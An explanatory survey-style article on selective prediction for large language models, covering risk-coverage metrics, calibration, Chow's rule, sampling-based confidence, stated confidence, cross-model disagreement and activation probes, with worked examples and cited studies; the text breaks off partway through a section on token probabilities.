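# Selective prediction for large language models: rejecting likely wrong answers without access to the model's internals

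## What it means for a system to reject an answer

Selective prediction is a machine learning technique in which a system answers some of the questions it receives and withholds its answers to the rest, so that the answers it gives are more often right. The idea dates from the 1950s and for most of its history concerned classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. It has a new use in large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a prompt, because their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones.

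The target model, the language model whose answers the system accepts or rejects, first answers the question. A scoring procedure then gives the answer a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system shows the user the answer. Otherwise it abstains, either by reporting that it has no reliable answer or by passing the question to a person or a stronger model. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ makes the prediction and $g$ equals 1 when the score is at least the threshold and 0 otherwise. The selection function $g$ does not change the target model's answer, so the system may well withhold a good one.

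A confidence score can come from a source other than the target model, and it need not reflect anything the model outputs about itself. It also need not depend on the answer. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a question together with its answer from scores for the question alone. With a question-only score, the system can decide whether to reject before the target model generates any text, so it can avoid generating an answer that it would discard.

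### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe the system at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of questions for which it gives an answer, and risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. For a system that answers a set $A$ out of $N$ questions,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{number of wrong answers in } A}{|A|}.$$

A system can easily lower its risk by abstaining on nearly every question. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an imaginary model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with another that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to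 withhold. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair test compares the models' risk at the same coverage.

For example, suppose a system gives ten answers, which we sort from the highest confidence score to the lowest. Marking each as correct (C) or wrong (W) gives C C C C W C C W W W. Lowering the threshold accepts the answers one at a time, from left to right.

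| Answers shown | Latest answer | Wrong so far | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | C | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | C | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | C | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | W | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | C | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | C | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | W | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | W | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | W | 4 | 100% | 40% |

The risk is 40% with no abstention and 20% at half coverage. Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk does not always rise with coverage. Here it falls between 50% and 70% coverage because two correct answers follow the wrong one in fifth place. An operator who can accept 15% errors should show seven answers. Stopping at five is never better, because showing seven gives higher coverage and lower risk.

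The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For the ten answers in the table, it is the mean of the risk column, about 0.149. If the scores carried no information, the risk would stay at the overall error rate at every coverage level, and the AURC would be 0.40. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this value as its random baseline. A perfect ordering, with all six correct answers ahead of the four wrong ones, would still give 0.113 rather than zero, because full coverage includes the errors. The AURC here exceeds this minimum by 0.037, a difference called the excess-AURC.

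Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the expected risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. Nobody chooses coverage that way, which is one reason to look at the curve as well as the area. Another is that AURC weighs errors very unevenly. In the example, the wrong answer in fifth place counts in every row from there down, so it contributes 0.085 of the 0.149, while the one in tenth place contributes 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to averaging risk among accepted answers over thresholds at all, and adds that excess-AURC, intended as a pure measure of ordering, still depends on the accuracy of the underlying classifier. An alternative, AUGRC, averages the share of *all* questions that the system both accepts and gets wrong. For the ten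 answers in the example, it is 0.12. Errors still count for less the lower they are ranked, but those near the top are not penalized as heavily as in AURC.

### Ranking and calibration

Another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), shows how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how many answers are wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half a win, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

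The six correct and four wrong answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The three wrong answers at the bottom rank below all six correct ones, which makes 18 pairs in the right order. The wrong answer in fifth place ranks below four correct answers and above two, which adds four more. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.92.

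AURC and AUROC can disagree when the target models differ. A second model that errs on 10% of questions and whose scores are pure noise has an AURC of 0.10, better than the 0.149 of the example, even though its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Whether this is a defect of AURC depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a complete system cares about the errors that reach users, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC over AUROC for comparing systems with different underlying models. If the choice is between two scores for the same model, AUROC can be used to rank them.

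Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers that score 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

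A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a perfectly calibrated model as lying on the diagonal and an overconfident one as lying below it.

Good calibration does not imply good ranking, or vice versa. If all ten answers get a score of 0.6 and six are correct, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the system can only show every answer or none. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant score to make this point. If the answers instead keep their original order and get scores of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90, the average score is 0.945 while the accuracy is 0.60. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE is then 0.345, which is very poor. Because the order has not changed, the AUROC is still 22/24 and every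 row of the table stays the same.

Inflated scores are easier to repair than a bad order. An operator with some past answers and their outcomes can fit a curve that maps inflated scores down to realistic ones. If the curve always rises, it preserves the order of the answers, and with it AUROC and the risk-coverage curve, so it cannot fix a bad order. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) evaluated seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam professionally translated from English into African languages. Scores based on the models' own answer probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its errors down to its English rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating each language separately lowered the calibration error but did not change that share. The 7.6% is, if anything, too high,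 because Grimbly chose the thresholds in hindsight, on the same answers used for the evaluation.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment, whereas Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put ranking first. Ranking matters more for rejection, because a poor ranking limits how well any threshold can work, while a few hundred past outcomes are usually enough to choose a reasonable threshold even if the scores are miscalibrated. Calibration matters more when a person reads the score, or when no past outcomes exist and the threshold has to be set directly from how much harm an error would do.

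A system can attempt the right proportion of questions and still choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to solve a problem or delegate it before attempting it. One version of a small model chose to solve 82.4% of the math problems in a test and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. With another training method, 87.8% were correct.

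Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for current models on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the system would show about 36 correct answers and two wrong ones, and withhold the other 62. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still around 28% of the correct answers, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. The exact percentages are specific to that simulation, since two scores with the same AUROC can have quite different curves, but they show that a system may have to withhold a large share of its answers even when its AUROC seems respectable.

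### Chow's rule and the history of the reject option

Where the threshold should sit depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer at hand is wrong. Showing it has an expected cost of

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p,$$

and withholding it costs $d$ for certain. The cheaper choice is to answer when $p < d$ and abstain when $p > d$. At $p = d$ it makes no difference. This is Chow's rule.

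Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong answer does $500 of damage and passing the question to a human expert costs $20, then $d$ is 0.04, and the system should show only answers with better than a 96% chance of being right. If abstaining costs as much as being wrong, the system should never abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) stresses that the rule requires knowing only whether the probability of being correct is above the threshold. With $d = 0.2$, the system shows any answer whose chance of being correct exceeds 0.8, so it doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96.

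In the ten-answer example, showing the first four answers gives a loss of $6d$, from six abstentions. Showing the first seven gives a loss of $1 + 3d$, from one error and three abstentions. Stopping at four is better when $6d < 1 + 3d$, that is, when $d$ is below one third. One third is also the error rate among the three extra answers, so the comparison applies Chow's rule to a block of answers instead of a single answer.

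The rule is named after Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition and the general relation between error rate and rejection rate. That analysis assumed the probabilities were fully known, but real systems have only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a later paper on image classification, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. For example, when scores are poorly calibrated, a threshold of 0.96 may accept answers that are right only 70% of the time.

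Costs can also be hard to quantify, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages. Operators often prefer to set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or to set the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that these two formulations and Chow's lead to the same strategy. The system accepts an answer when its probability of error is below some cutoff and rejects it when the probability is above. If many answers fall exactly on the cutoff, the system accepts a suitable fraction of them at random. The score therefore doesn't need to be a probability. With the right cutoff, any number that ranks answers by their probability of error is enough.

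The cutoff for a target risk is looser than the target because the target applies to the average over all the answers shown rather than to each one. With a limit of 15%, the system can show an answer with a 30% chance of error if enough safer answers balance it. In the table, seven answers meet the limit even though one of the last three is wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the case in which the probabilities are unknown and the system has only a set of training examples. They defined coverage and risk, as above, in general form and asked what trade-offs between the two are achievable. They focused on classifiers that never err on the inputs they accept. Such a classifier is possible when the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates. It keeps every candidate that fits the training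 examples and rejects any input on which the remaining candidates disagree. The share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples. But for linear classifiers, an infinite family, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which guaranteeing zero risk requires rejecting everything, even when the labels contain no noise.

Seven years later Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep neural networks. They put a threshold on a score from a trained image classifier without changing the classifier, and most work on language models still does the same. They also added a procedure for choosing the threshold so that the risk stays under a set limit with high probability. Their experiments show that the error rate depends heavily on the choice of score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they compared two scores for the same classifier: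 the network's highest output value, and a measure of how much the output varies when parts of the network drop out at random. At 60% coverage, the error rate among accepted answers was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

### Levels of access

The scores an operator can use depend on how much of the target model the operator can see. With white-box access, the operator sees the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes text. With grey-box access, the operator sees only token probabilities, which the model assigns to each word or word fragment it might write next. With black-box access, the operator sees only the text. *GENUINE* (2025), a method for estimating uncertainty, groups its inputs by these levels of access and notes that activations are available only for open-source models.

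Papers differ in how they classify methods by the access they require. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two categories and counts token probabilities as white-box, as does *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), which also warns that many commercial model APIs do not return them. A method labeled "white-box" may therefore need the model's weights on the operator's own machine, or only the token probabilities that some paid APIs return.

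The term "black box" describes what a method can see but leaves open how often it calls the target model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods that work from text alone and observe that sampling, which means asking the model for several responses to the same question, is common among them. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one language model defends its answer in a series of checkable claims and a smaller verifier model challenges them. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the first model never changed its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this gave a coverage of 77% with 84.2% of the reported answers correct, a risk of about 16%. The method reads only text and takes roughly three model calls per question,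 while the alternatives in the same comparison include one that takes eight calls and one that takes nine.

In the other sense of "black-box", the system cannot call the target model and has only a record of its past answers. A detector of this kind is separate from the target model and estimates whether the model's answer is correct without calling it. It needs correctness labels, which record whether particular past answers were right or wrong. These labels depend on how an error is defined, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) documents that this definition changes from one benchmark to the next. Below, "black-box" refers only to access to the model, not to the number of calls.

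### Likely errors and harmful requests

Chatbots also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) propose that a system should abstain under any of three conditions. The first is that the question is unanswerable, because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know. The second is that the model is likely to get it wrong. The third is that the request conflicts with human values, as when an answer would endanger someone's safety or privacy.

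In selective prediction, rejecting an answer, or abstaining, means withholding it because it is probably wrong, whether the model itself declines or an outside rule blocks it. This often includes answers to ambiguous questions, since they have a fair chance of missing what the person meant. It does not include refusing harmful requests. Instructions for making a poison are most dangerous when they are correct, so a filter that withholds low-confidence answers can block the flawed instructions and let the accurate ones through.

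There are four main ways to decide whether to reject an answer. An operator can query the target model again to check whether it repeats its answer or to get a stated confidence. With grey-box or white-box access, an operator can compute a score from the token probabilities or activations behind the answer. Developers who control the model's weights can train it to respond that it does not know. Finally, an operator can use a detector trained on the model's past mistakes, without changing the target model or querying it again. The detector makes the decision from the question alone or from the question and answer together.

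## Asking the model again: repeated answers and stated confidence

An operator can check whether a model repeats its answer, or ask it to state its confidence, with only black-box access and no correctness labels. Either method can therefore be used on the first day, with a commercial model and in a subject where nobody has recorded which past answers were wrong. If the vendor replaces the model, the next score comes from the new model.

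Repeating a question is informative because the software draws each token at random, according to the model's token probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely tokens. Repeated runs will agree if nearly all the probability leads to one answer, and differ if it is spread over many. The method works to the extent that right answers recur more consistently than wrong ones.

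### From repeated answers to a score

In majority agreement, the operator samples several responses to the same question, extracts the final answer from each and shows the most common one. This procedure, called self-consistency, became popular as a way to raise accuracy, but the share of responses that give the most common answer also serves as a confidence score. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, the score is 0.7.

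The majority share ignores how the other responses are distributed. Entropy takes them into account. If $p_c$ is the share of responses that give answer $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

It is zero when all $k$ responses agree and reaches $\ln k$ when all of them differ. The system withholds the answer when the entropy is above a threshold. For ten responses in groups of 7, 2 and 1,

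$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same majority share but an entropy of 0.94. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, even if they are all wrong.

Answers are easy to count when each is a number or an option letter. In free text, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as different answers, and ten differently worded statements of one fact would have the maximum entropy of about 2.30. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the responses by meaning. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) draw ten responses at a high temperature. A smaller language model judges whether one response entails another, and two responses belong to the same group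 if each entails the other. They then apply the entropy formula to the group sizes, as in the example. The answer shown to the user comes from a separate run at low temperature. The entropy describes the whole set of ten responses, so it is the same whether the displayed answer matches the group of seven or the group of one.

Semantic entropy does well for a method that uses no labels. Phillips and colleagues measured an average AUROC across four small models of 0.83 on trivia questions, 0.76 on biomedical questions and 0.70 on medical exam questions. On all three sets, it scored higher than both token probabilities and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and was trained on labeled answers.

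Longer answers pose another problem because a passage can be mostly right but contain a false statement. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, samples further responses and compares them with the original. As Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Models Hesitate*, it measures consistency over a whole passage by similarity of meaning, so it does not need to extract a single final answer. Suppose a model writes a short biography with an invented birthplace. Further biographies will probably repeat the well-known facts but give other birthplaces, which suggests that the original birthplace may be wrong.

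### A test of answer instability

Arana and colleagues tested plain entropy over extracted answers, which they call answer instability. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five responses for each of the 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were 50 grade-school math problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad knowledge exam), and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits.

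All five responses agreed in 421 pairs, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99 pairs, 61.6% of the majority answers were wrong. Withholding the answer whenever any response disagrees therefore cuts the risk from about 19% to 9.5%, at 81% coverage.

The operator can find this threshold without past outcomes. With five responses, entropy has only seven possible values, and the smallest above zero is 0.50, for a 4–1 split. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore accepts only unanimous answers. Raising the threshold to 0.6 also accepted the 4–1 splits, which increased coverage to 94.2% but lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%. By these figures, more than half of the added answers were wrong, so even one differing response was a strong sign of error.

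The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the constraint prompts inflate these numbers. The AUROC was 0.963 on those prompts, against 0.656 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on the math problems. For the constraint prompts, the entropy is calculated from a program's verdicts on whether the responses met the constraint, and an operator who has such a program can reject the failures directly. Arana and colleagues also found no advantage for semantic entropy over their simpler measure, which is unsurprising because they grouped answers by exact match instead of by meaning, making the two measures nearly identical.

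### Stated confidence and announced payoffs

An operator can get a stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, from a single response. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model to follow its answer with a decimal from 0 (completely unsure) to 1 (completely sure). They first tried this with GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Rewording the request or changing the scale to 0–20 or 0–100 made little difference. The stated confidence had a correlation of about 0.54 with the model's token probabilities and was about as badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) near 0.4. The model was wrong on 62% of the questions, yet when it didn't decline to answer, it usually stated a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

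Even so, ranking answers by stated confidence can be useful. When GPT-5 mini answered nearly every question, 53% of its answers were wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence lowered the error rate to 32%.

A simpler method is to tell the model it may answer "I don't know". This gives the operator little control, because the instruction does not specify how uncertain the model should be before it abstains. With the same wording, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

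I-CALM is a prompt meant to fill this gap by telling the model the payoffs for its answers. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, including telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, it must still give its best guess, so that the researchers can check whether that answer would have been wrong.

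The scoring implies a threshold, as in Chow's rule. If $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ points on average and abstaining earns 0.4, so answering is better only when $q$ is above 0.7. The cutoff would be 0.6 with an abstention reward of 0.2 and 0.9 with a reward of 0.8, so coverage should fall steadily as the reward grows.

Coverage did not fall steadily as the reward for abstaining rose. With GPT-5 mini, it was 59% at a reward of 0.2, 56% at 0.4, 59% at 0.6 and 61% at 0.8. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme values. A penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer should restrict the model to answers with a 99.4% chance of being correct, but the risk stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points, more than any answer could earn, the model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. Offering some reward does have an effect,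 since adding the 0.4 points in a version without the principles lowered coverage from 85% to 69%. But an operator cannot set the threshold by telling the model how bad errors and abstentions really are.

The natural rival to I-CALM is a plain threshold on stated confidence, set so that both methods answer the same share of questions.

| Model | Coverage | Risk with confidence threshold | Risk with I-CALM |
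|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the threshold in abstention quality, which they define as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3 8B, the oldest and weakest of the three models, which improved by 78%. Gemini improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini got 8% worse. For these two newer models, the plain threshold works about as well, and the operator can adjust it freely. Neither method helps much when the model lacks the facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini was wrong 87.3% of the time when it answered every question. With I-CALM, it answered 74% of the questions and was wrong on 87.1% of those.

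### Confidence in the facts behind an answer

In Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the model states its confidence before it answers. In the version that Şenol (2026) treats as primary in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, the first prompt instructs the model to list the pieces of information the question requires. The second instructs it to rate its support for each piece from 0 to 1. If the average rating is at least 0.9, a third prompt instructs it to answer based on the accepted pieces. Otherwise, the system abstains.

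Şenol tested Chain-of-Self-Questioning on eleven model families, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models answered 13.1% of the questions wrongly on average. Chain-of-Self-Questioning lowered this to 8.9%, at a coverage of 87.6%, and all eleven models improved. Part of the drop comes from answering fewer questions, since withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the figure to 11.5%. The risk among the answers shown fell less, from 13.1% to 10.3%.

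The abstentions were better than random, but only about 31% of them fell on questions that the same model got wrong with step-by-step prompting. The other 69% fell on questions it got right, so the system gave up more than two correct answers for each error it avoided. The method did better on 300 open-ended questions from real search queries, where five models had much more room to improve. Risk fell from 41% to 33% at 83% coverage.

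Here too, the threshold gives only coarse control over coverage. On TruthfulQA, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Şenol compared the method only with prompts that never abstain, so the experiment doesn't show whether listing the required facts works better than asking for one confidence number, which takes one call instead of three.

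### Errors that repeat

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. This happened in 40 of the 101 errors in the answer-instability test. A stricter threshold cannot remove these errors, because their entropy is already zero. Rejecting answers by entropy therefore could not reduce the risk on the test's prompts to 5% at any coverage.

Some unanimous errors may depend on the prompt. Arana and colleagues also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning when the five responses disagreed, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, the figure expected if every unstable error disappeared and the 40 unanimous ones remained. When they made the same request for all 520 pairs, accuracy was 100%. Taken at face value, this means that changing the prompt also removed the unanimous errors, so agreement across five runs of one prompt had overstated how stable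 the answers were. A perfect score on MMLU questions from four models, two of them small, is surprising and needs replication.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all give the same answer, even if the wording differs. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling can therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

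They also measured how well semantic entropy separates correct answers from each kind of error, using four models and two question sets. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low AUROC for self-consistent errors follows largely from their definition, because their entropy is about zero and no correct answer can have a lower one. Asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probability it gave to "True", which requires grey-box access, worked somewhat better on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

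Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong ones match. For example, if five wrong answers consist of three of one kind and two of another, 4 of the 10 possible pairs match, which gives 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two model sizes), including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on competition math. It also rose in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

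Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct, from 37% to 14%. An operator would therefore have fewer errors to catch, but agreement among answers would be less useful for detecting those that remain. Althoubi studied voting rather than rejection, so his experiment does not show which effect matters more for a risk-coverage curve.

Agreement can also have causes unrelated to the content of the question. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. In a control that shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the model favoring certain positions in the list. The 48% is a rough figure because students collected the data in separate runs, with no record of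 the exact model versions.

### Comparing the answer with other models' answers

Different models often repeat different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model can therefore expose many errors that repeated sampling from the first would miss.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They take $S_{\text{own}}$, the average similarity in meaning among the target model's own answers, and $S_{\text{cross}}$, the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models. From these they calculate

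$$\text{AU} = 1 - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad \text{EU} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) here measures how much a model's repeated answers differ from one another. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) measures how much more they differ from other models' answers, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. Suppose a model repeats one wrong answer, and its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3. AU is then 0, which wrongly suggests that the answer is safe to accept, while EU and TU are both 0.7. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out of the sum, so TU depends only on how far they differ from the other models' answers.

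Hamidieh and colleagues compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one, to keep the number of samples equal. Averaged over five target models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the total had a higher AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

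Most of the benefit comes at low coverage. On the multi-fact questions the AURC fell from 0.304 to 0.206, but accuracy at 90% coverage rose only from 64.9% to 66.9%. On six of the ten tasks, accuracy at 90% coverage did not rise. The score also works poorly when a question has many good answers. Two models can write different but correct summaries of an article, and the score would count the difference as uncertainty. If all the models make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the score would count their agreement as confidence.

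### Adding a correctness probe

In a March 2026 paper, Phillips and colleagues address repeated errors with a signal from inside the target model. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA (medical exams). They measured semantic entropy and also trained a probe on the model's activations to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be correct. They combined the two scores with a simple regression. The AUROC on TriviaQA was as follows:

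| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Qwen is the clearest case of what the paper calls the "confidently wrong" regime. Many of its answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so entropy could not rank them. The probe gave these answers different scores and often marked the wrong ones as riskier. The combined score cut Qwen's excess-AURC on TriviaQA from 0.094 to 0.046.

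Phillips and colleagues also tested whether a system keeps to the error rate its operator asks for. They chose thresholds on one set of questions to meet targets between 5% and 30%, then measured the actual error rate on another set. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average gap between target and actual error rate was 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy and 5.7 with the combined score. For Ministral on BioASQ, the scores based on entropy alone could bring the error rate below 15% only at very low coverage, whereas the combined scores could do so at higher coverage.

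Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally improves on entropy alone. Their detailed results support this better for entropy scores that take less compute, such as one based on token probabilities, than for semantic entropy. The combined score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, and a lower excess-AURC in 7. For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Each test set had about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

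The probe also requires labeled answers to train it and access to the model's activations to run it, neither of which repeated sampling needs. Phillips and colleagues trained it on about 700 labeled answers for each model and question set.

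## Reading signals inside the model

To choose each token, a language model computes lists of numbers in each layer, then turns the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An operator who can see some of these numbers can compute a confidence score from the same run that produced the answer, whereas repeated sampling only shows what happens in other runs. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports that its method takes about 80 microseconds per score, against at least 10 seconds for SelfCheckGPT, which needs extra responses. Internal signals may also reflect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text, since chat models learn to give an answer whenever they can.

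### Token probabilities and sequence likelihood

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so its token probability can serve directly as the score. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this with 14 chat models on five question sets. Most of the models were overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the rest, but their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. The average AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Twenty labeled questions were enough to choose a threshold that improved results in a test with penalties for wrong answers.

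A longer answer has one probability per token. Multiplying them gives the sequence likelihood, the probability that the model writes exactly that text, but this product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens,

$$\bar{p} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right),$$

which is 0.95 for the same answer.

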